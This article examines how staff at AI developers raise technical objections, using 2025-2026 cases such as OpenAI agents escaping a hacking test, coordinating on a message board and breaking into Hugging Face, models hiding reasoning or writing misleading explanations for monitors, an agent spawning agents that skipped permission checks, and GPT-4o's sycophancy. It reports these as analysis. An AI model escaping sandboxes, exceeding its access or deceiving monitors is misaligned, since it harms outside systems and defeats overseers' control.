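# Internal dissent channels and shared blind spots at AI developers

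## What is internal technical dissent, and what would a trusted channel for it be?

Internal technical dissent is staff disagreement with their own organisation's technical judgements or decisions, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. At the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, staff may dispute the company's view of how dangerous a new model is, or whether its safeguards are good enough for release. These companies test their own models, sometimes with outside help, so an employee is often the first person able to notice a mistake. A dissent channel is any recognised way to get an objection to someone who has the power to change the decision. It can be a formal hotline or just a standing item in a review meeting.

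For example, an engineer might think that a test she helped run underestimates a new model's ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The model scored below the level at which the company would require extra safeguards, but the testers gave it only one attempt at each question and asked it to answer straight away. Someone determined to misuse the model would let it try many times and keep the best result (best-of-N), and would tell it to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting). With those methods, the same model might score above that level. Testers call it under-elicitation when a test draws out less than a model can do.

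Nobody has broken a rule here. The test plan sets no number of attempts, and the colleague who ran the test followed the plan.

A similar case occurred at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind. It had disclosed the gap in an internal report and thought the risk of serious under-elicitation was low. But Anthropic counted the gap as a lapse from the letter of its policy, whereas the imaginary engineer has only an argument about evidence.

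### From the engineer to the board

She starts with the colleague who ran the test. He could settle the matter by agreeing to rerun it, but he thinks the model scored so far below the threshold that extra attempts would make no difference. She then goes to their manager, who has a release date to meet and no strong view on best-of-N. The manager can order a rerun, pass the objection up, or write a summary for the company's safety committee that gives the score and leaves out the objection.

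The structure above the manager varies between companies. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the company's research teams train and test the models. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before public release. A body of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group may look at the test results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, the group can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", a costlier study that may involve outside experts or laboratory work. If the automated test results stay below preset levels, the group may recommend no further action.

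The engineer's objection would matter most at this point. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold may consider how robust the test method was, but they can only account for weaknesses they know about.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, and has a Safety and Security Committee for oversight. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee is independent, and company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases. So unless someone reaches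 the committee by another route, it depends on the people whose decisions it oversees to tell it about the engineer's test.

OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's November 2026 account still includes both the advisory group and the board committee.

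Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states the company's aim of having credible, independent parties review its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the adequacy of its safeguards. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. An outside reviewer might spot the single-attempt problem without hearing from the engineer, provided the report describes how the testers ran the test.

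### Dissent, misconduct reports and whistleblowing

A misconduct report is a claim that someone has broken a law or a company policy. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. The engineer could make the same technical argument in ordinary dissent, a misconduct report or whistleblowing. Her complaint to her manager about the number of attempts is plain technical dissent. If the manager then deleted her objection from a report that company policy required to be complete, she could report the deletion as misconduct. If she came to believe that the model was dangerous, telling the board's committee would be internal whistleblowing, and telling a regulator would be external whistleblowing.

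Many companies have a hotline for fraud, bribery and harassment, but it would be a poor channel for a safety objection like the engineer's. An investigator who takes a fraud report collects documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether anyone broke a rule. In the engineer's case, the investigator would correctly find that the tester had followed the plan and close the file, leaving the test as weak as before. The tester would also have spent weeks under investigation over a difference of opinion, which would probably make the next conversation about test design harder.

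Secrecy also makes technical disputes harder to resolve. Investigators keep a fraud case among a few people to protect the accuser and the accused, but a dispute about evidence needs people who can check the numbers and argue back. Anonymity also gives a dissenter little protection when only four people know how a test was run. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates safety concerns from misconduct partly because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context.

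### Unspoken doubts, lost warnings and shared blind spots

An objection can come to nothing in several ways, and it matters which.

An unspoken doubt is a concern that at least one staff member holds but does not voice. For example, an engineer might notice a flaw but say nothing because they remember what happened to the last person who delayed a release. Such doubts are hard to document because they leave no record. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed published a letter saying they worried that the company's statements about them had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported. OpenAI denied their account and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*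 (2026). The letter is weak evidence that staff actually stayed silent, because its signatories were in a dispute with the company and were describing how people they no longer worked with felt.

A lost warning is a concern that someone raised but that either did not reach the decision-maker or got no reasoned answer from them. The engineer's objection becomes a lost warning when her manager leaves it out of the summary. It would also be one if the safety committee read it, approved the release and never told her why.

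Some cases are borderline. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat that this was "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A worry that stays in a chat among peers is a lost warning under the definition used here, because somebody voiced it. But these worries may not have stayed there, since The Irish Times also reported that some AI workers were by then urging top executives to pause.

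A shared blind spot is a flaw that nobody in the organisation sees, because everyone relies on the same assumptions, data or tools. Suppose every team at the company tests its models with the same software, which allows one attempt per question, and nobody, including the engineer, has thought to ask whether one attempt is enough. Nobody has kept quiet out of fear or ignored a message. A possible real example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face. Business Today reported that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. This was a shared blind spot only if nobody at OpenAI had doubted those assumptions beforehand. If somebody had, the failure was an unspoken doubt or a lost warning.

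Each failure needs a different remedy. People with unspoken doubts need to face less risk in speaking and have some reason to think it will do any good. To keep warnings from getting lost, the company can require that objections be passed on, recorded and answered. Neither measure directly addresses a blind spot, because staff cannot report what they have not noticed. To find blind spots, the company needs people who bring different assumptions or test the model with different tools. The failures can also reinforce one another, and one account of how is the psychologist Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, in which a cohesive group strives for agreement at the expense of a realistic appraisal of alternatives.

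### What makes a channel trusted

A trusted channel is a dissent channel that staff expect to be safe to use and likely to get a reasoned answer. For the engineer to expect that, the channel would need the following:

- Safety from retaliation, which means any adverse treatment of a person because they raised a concern. Leaving her off the next project counts, as well as firing her.
- Access to someone with authority. A sympathetic listener who can neither delay the release nor reach anyone who can is of little use.
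- Technical competence in the reviewer, who has to judge whether more attempts would have moved the score.
- Independence from the decision under challenge. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published in late 2025, found a major conflict of interest in OpenAI's channels because they ran through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. In the policy of January 2026 the compliance team manages the hotline and oversees the review of concerns.
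- A reasoned answer, one that deals with her argument. "The committee has considered your concern" does not.
- Appeal to someone whom the first answer does not bind.

Some of these requirements conflict. The people most competent to judge the test are likely to be those who built it, and they are the least independent. An outsider is independent but may need weeks to learn what the engineer's colleague already knows. Anonymity protects the engineer but slows detailed exchanges. A company has to compromise, perhaps by having a reviewer from another technical team give the first answer and someone outside the management line hear the appeal.

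Trust depends on what staff expect, so a written promise cannot create it alone. OpenAI had a written ban on retaliation months before it dismissed the three researchers. Colleagues who cannot see the evidence in such a case cannot tell whether the dismissal was justified or a punishment, and some may keep quiet even if it was justified.

A trusted channel also does not guarantee that the person who objects will win. Suppose the committee sends the engineer results showing that another team gave the model a hundred attempts at each question, with step-by-step reasoning, and the score barely rose. She may still disagree, but the channel has worked, because someone with authority heard her warning and reasonably overruled it. OpenAI similarly tells staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, so long as the decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful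 debate. That standard is fair, although a manager could cite it to dismiss any objection. The committee's results would let the engineer, or anyone who looked later, check whether the reasoning was sound.

### The warnings nobody counts

The main difficulty with the evidence about dissent is that people remember a warning when disaster follows. Investigators search the files and find the memo, and its author gets credit for having foreseen the problem. Almost no one looks for the warnings that turned out to be mistaken, so their number is rarely known.

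An inquiry that studies only disasters cannot show how well staff warnings predict harm. Suppose that companies release 400 models, that 4 of the releases end in serious harm, and that staff warned before each of the 4. If staff also warned before 196 of the 396 harmless releases, then 4 of the 200 releases with a warning, or 2%, went badly, and none of the 200 without one did. The warnings were informative, even though no harm followed 98% of the releases with a warning. If staff had instead warned before all 400 releases, the chief executive could not have used the warnings to decide which models to hold back. The inquiry would find warnings before 4 out of 4 disasters in either case.

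An uncounted warning may still have been right. The company may have fixed the problem in response, so effective warnings can go uncounted along with mistaken ones. Or the engineer may have been right about the test, and the company avoided harm only because nobody tried to misuse the model. It is fairer to judge a warning, and the decision to overrule it, by the reasons and evidence available at the time than by what happened next.

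Mistaken warnings also do harm, because acting on them delays work. When OpenAI tightened the requirements for its training runs in August 2026, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the runs met them, Business Today reported. The delay may well have been justified after the Hugging Face break-in. A dissent channel is useful only if the company sometimes accepts such delays, but a company that accepted them for every objection would seldom release anything.

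Testimony from whistleblowers is biased in the same way. A journalist who has worked with many of them writes in the Transformer article that almost all had tried and failed with an official channel before they approached the media or legislators. This is useful evidence about how external disclosures come about, but it cannot show how often official channels fail, because employees who got a satisfactory answer had no reason to contact a journalist.

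Better figures would need the companies' help. Karl Koch, founder of the campaign group AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants developers to publish how often staff use their internal channels and how each case ended. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when Transformer reported this in late 2025. These figures would still omit objections that colleagues settle between themselves, and they would not show which overruled warnings were right. To find that out, a company would have to rerun the engineer's test with the extra attempts some months after the release.

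## What happened when staff at AI developers warned of a problem?

The best-documented warnings at an AI developer were made at OpenAI in the months before July 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally.

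By then, two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring of tests, and other staff had seen agents breaking the rules. The public knows about the emails only through a newspaper whose reporters read them. OpenAI disclosed what the other staff saw in its report on the incident.

### The emails to OpenAI's executives

The two employees wrote that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The New York Times reported the exchange on 29 September 2026, in an article that DT Next republished in full.

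Some of the article's claims are better supported than others. Its reporters saw the emails in which the employees set out their worry, but they relied on the workers' word for the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. The workers spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter. Two employees also told the reporters that staff had been raising concerns about the safety of tests for months, and that the company had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly each time. The article says only that the emails were sent some months before the agents went out of control. It does not identify the tests they were about, so it is unclear whether they concerned the kind of test that later went wrong.

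Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company took any security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and had slowed some of its AI development. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. His printed remarks do not address the emails. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses in the article, and the lawsuit is another reason to want the emails made public.

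The headline of Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shorter version of the article, slightly overstates what happened. The executives did reply, giving the release date as their reason. They did not argue that the monitoring was good enough or explain why the risk was worth taking. On this account, the emails were a lost warning because they reached people who could have changed the tests but got no reasoned answer.

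OpenAI has since nearly conceded the employees' point. It wrote in its August 2026 technical report that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work and had paid less attention to research and testing. The company estimated that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, security staff would have received an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check that estimate, which makes the new system look good. But if the two employees meant this sort of monitoring, they were right that it was missing.

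Heeding the emails might not have prevented the break-in. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, and no ignored emails have come to light at those companies, though some may exist. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, lists questions about its incidents that the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk.

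The emails also concerned work that mostly happens before OpenAI's formal safety reviews. The research model behind most of the break-in was still in testing, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, were responsible for many day-to-day security decisions. So an objection to how a test was running would have had to reach one of them, or someone close to them, before the test ended.

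### What OpenAI's staff saw between May and July

OpenAI set out the earlier signs of trouble in the same technical report. At several points its staff had part of the picture.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account mentions no action |
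| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, which were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Staff traced it to the company's own agents and told Hugging Face |

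The behaviour the team saw in late May was plainly not what OpenAI intended. The company says it means its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, and that it had not enabled internet access in many of the settings where the new research models were training. OpenAI does not say in its account whether the team told anyone. The team's members may have been worried and kept it to themselves (an unspoken doubt), told someone who did not pass it on (a lost warning), or taken the behaviour for a curiosity and had no doubt to voice.

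The on-call staff on 27 June had a harder decision. The agents were behaving like hackers, but during a hacking test, so someone who didn't know about the May sighting could easily have concluded that the test was working. Had the staff known about it, they would have had evidence that agents had been coordinating for a month and had already reached the internet.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or that the agents' communications were significant. That was more than five weeks after the internal team had seen the board, and eight days after the on-call staff had. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

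A shared blind spot only partly explains the break-in. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known of the software flaw that the agents used to get out in July. But staff in at least two places had seen agents doing things that the company's safeguards should have prevented, and this information did not reach the leaders who needed it. Even the victim's announcement did not lead OpenAI to put the information together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

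*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI said more mildly that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is a fair defence of the decision on 27 June, if the people who made it knew only what was in front of them, but a weaker defence of what happened in May, because the internet access was already forbidden when the team saw it. OpenAI also had reason to choose its words carefully, since the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed it earlier in the week the report came out.

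OpenAI's remedy is a new protocol for misbehaving models that will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause or end the work. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects the staff on duty to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the new monitoring system's most severe alerts is false.

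The protocol covers misbehaviour that either employees or monitors detect, so it should help a team in the position of the one in May. It would help the two employees who sent the emails less, because they had no misbehaving agent to report. They were objecting to how the company ran its tests, which has no obvious place in a list of behaviours that trigger an alarm.

Outsiders also had trouble reporting security flaws to OpenAI. Patrick Wardle, of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, told The New York Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in September stalled in the official reporting programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly. In July, when the security firm Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the firm's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI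 paid the firm $6,500. Pusateri said that OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. A reporting system that works best for people with friends at the company is a poor one, though Wardle's experience is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats its own staff.

### Testers' unease about GPT-4o, and an earlier case at Google

Decision-makers can also receive a warning, weigh it and still make the wrong decision. OpenAI describes such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

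Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests and tried the update on a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talk to each new model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more bothered by a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy.

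OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to withdraw the update.

The testers' unease reached the people deciding on the launch, who considered it and had a reason for overruling it, so this was not a lost warning in the strict sense. The company does not say what it told the testers. The flaw was closer to a shared blind spot, since nobody had identified it and none of the measurements could detect it. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as one of the rewards in training, and it believes this helped to make the model more agreeable. The trial with users also relied on measures such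 as thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such measures. The testers were judging by something other than the ratings, which is probably why they noticed something was wrong.

OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them, and then built a test for it. Still, the decision was harder than it looks now. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that developers often come across models that seem odd, that it can be very hard to say what is off about them, and that a release involves hundreds of signals.

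OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence rests on judgement and the metrics look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and add tests for sycophancy. The promise doesn't specify how many testers must be uneasy, or how uneasy they must be, to stop a launch.

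Two years earlier, Google had overruled much more specific objections than those of the GPT-4o testers. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tried Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, before its public launch that March had found its answers false and sometimes dangerous, and that one had asked colleagues on an internal message board not to launch it. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the company's head of AI governance overruled a risk assessment in which members of her team found that Bard was not ready. She said that senior leaders had reviewed the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch. If that is right, Google's leaders knew of the warning and launched anyway, as happened with GPT-4o.

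### The filters that were missing at Anthropic

A serious gap in Anthropic's safeguards lasted eleven months, possibly without anyone warning of it. Since May 2025 Anthropic has released models with classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block help with building biological weapons. Until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) took the details from the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The firms that supplied the contractors had vetted them, but many used screening too weak to stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic plans for.

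The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. An employee who checked the log for suspicious conversations on these platforms would have found none, whether or not any contractor had asked about biological weapons.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search the stored conversations from the whole period. The model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it still raised its rating of the danger its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

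The Next Web does not mention anyone who had raised the problem before. Neither does *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent security blogger's reading of the company's document, which describes the gap as one that Anthropic had not noticed. Anthropic admitted that its first risk report, published in February while the filters were still off, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An outside reviewer who worked from that report would probably have missed the platforms too, unless the reviewer thought to ask what it left out.

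This makes the gap the best candidate for a true shared blind spot among the known cases, but it may not be one. Somebody chose the setting, and the people who spent months trying to get dangerous answers out of the models on these platforms were well placed to notice that nothing was blocking them. They may have assumed that Anthropic had turned the filters off on purpose for their exercises. If one of them wondered about it and said nothing, or asked a manager and got no answer, the failure was not a shared blind spot, and better logging would fix only part of it.

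Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report describes at least two more problems that the company was slow to notice. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start other agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of those deleted many other jobs. The monitoring did not cover these agents, so staff learned of the problem from the missing jobs.

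The other problem concerned models' written reasoning, which Anthropic reads for signs of bad behaviour. If training rewards a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write what its overseers want to see. The company therefore tries to keep the reasoning out of the scoring, but it had repeatedly failed to do so. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary on the document, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the reasoning had leaked into the scoring in 5.1% of the training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been looking for such leaks and believed they had removed almost all of them, but then found more. Their mistake can be explained without supposing that any colleague kept quiet.

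### Findings that changed a decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A New York Times article published in DT Next attributes the decision to security concerns that the company's researchers had raised. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

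This is the clearest known case of an internal finding at OpenAI that stopped a release. The company gave up the release because of what its tests had found, within months of telling two employees that tests had to keep pace with the release schedule. OpenAI may have learned to listen, but executives also need much less persuading after a serious incident. The Hugging Face break-in had set off official investigations and a worldwide argument about AI safety. The week before it gave up the release, OpenAI had disclosed that its newest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected at the time. It had already paused training of its most advanced models.

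It is also unknown how the researchers raised their concerns. They may have had to overcome resistance from management, or simply reported their results through the normal review. If they went through the normal review, that would be a good sign about OpenAI's testing, but it would be little evidence of how the company treats an objection that isn't backed by a failed test.

Anthropic's August report describes a less dramatic case, which thezvi also quotes. While training the model that became Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company used examples in which a model misbehaves and then reports its own misbehaviour. The model was supposed to learn only the reporting, but because of a bug it also learned to misbehave. At that stage, it was about twice as likely as an earlier model at a comparable point in training to go along with a harmful answer that someone else had begun for it. Fixing the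 bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still went back to a point before the faulty examples and restarted the training.

Restarting threw away work on a model whose problem seemed mostly solved, so it is better evidence than a fix that sacrificed no work. Anthropic called it "an abundance of caution". thezvi welcomed the decision but thought the company should have treated it as the obvious thing to do. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic argued against restarting, so the case shows that the company acted on an unwelcome technical finding, but not what it would have done if managers had disputed the finding.

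People at Anthropic also disagreed over another decision in the same report, which raised the company's estimate of the risk that its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". The change followed incidents in cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The Next Web reports that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This detail comes from a review of the draft by one of Anthropic's models, which had access to internal messages and documents. Anthropic published the review with the report. The disagreement evidently reached the people who set the rating, and the more cautious side won. But the dissenters were senior, and changing a word in a report is much easier than holding back a product.

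A developer's decision not to release a model does not always mean that internal critics persuaded it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also said in August that it did not plan to release a system it calls Model 2, which appears to be stronger than the best model it had made available. Safety is one possible reason, but thezvi suggests that the company may have built Model 2 for specialised internal work, in which case staff may not have objected to its release at all.

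### The disputes over unreleased models in November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be sold safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in tests. They said some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them.

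Some insiders think the problems have a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. That would keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

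Both companies replied to Axios, and neither denied that the debates were taking place. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

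Several employees said they felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and others feared that executives would put profit before safety. Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled people, and the companies' own reports of escapes and hidden reasoning make the technical worries believable. But the evidence is thin because the sources are anonymous, some work outside the two companies, and Axios cites no internal messages or test results from the disputes. Axios also does not say which executives heard the objections or how they answered. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which followed up the story on 25 November, notes that Axios gave no response from executives to the charge about profit.

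It is too early to conclude that these warnings have failed. Staff are voicing them, and some leaders say similar things in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend), wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. Staff and executives seem to agree that the danger is real, but to disagree about how much to give up because of it. An executive who accepted everything the researchers said about a model might still train the next one for fear that a competitor would do so first. That executive would owe the staff an explanation.

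After the Axios report, Casar wrote that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. An employee who testified in public would give up the anonymity that Axios had granted. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a month earlier, and the company and the researchers disagree about the reasons.

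## What happens to AI developers' staff who keep objecting?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. All three had been objecting for months, partly through the company's own channels, and had also voiced alarm in public. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitoring models' written reasoning. Jasmine Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi recalled a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it let him say so.

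### The dismissals of October 2026

The dismissals followed an argument about how models reason. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, staff at AI companies had discussed new designs over the summer that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. These models might be more capable, but their overseers would have less to read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid this change. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he shared it with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI had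 authorised him to discuss it.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He told colleagues he was worried that METR would get too little access, while Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help interpret the records, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. He did so on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

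On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

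Each researcher gives a different reason for the dismissal. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* presents their accounts together, and they gave more detail in their open letter and to the Journal.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
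| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and left it in place after she asked to lose it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they had already sent to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and avoid developments that would make its models still harder to monitor. They also recommended that it reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, with written rules on how to work with outside safety groups.

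In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. In a staff memo on 7 October, a research leader said the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations and denied that it had fired anyone for speaking out. Two days later, OpenAI's research leaders went further, saying publicly that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company also told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

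Both sides want outside assessors and open debate about safety, and both think the whole industry must commit to keeping models' reasoning readable. OpenAI accepts that its objection to Wang was not the email access itself, but it has not said what the objection was. It says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the researchers mishandled anything and whether the rules were clear when they acted. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI calls those policies clear. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing its rules for outside contact as they stood in August, which would not expose anyone's personnel file.

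Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models, according to his post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The timing and the lack of written reasons give him grounds for suspicion. But there had been a real leak, on the subject two of the three fired researchers worked on. Pachocki had publicly voiced the same worry about monitoring and kept his job, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, though none was reported fired for signing. Balesni later said part of him wished the firings had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That explanation fits the public facts at least as well as the others.

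OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons to keep the evidence private, as thezvi concedes, but its remaining staff still have to decide what is safe to do. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, but it is better evidence of fear than the general worry in the letter.

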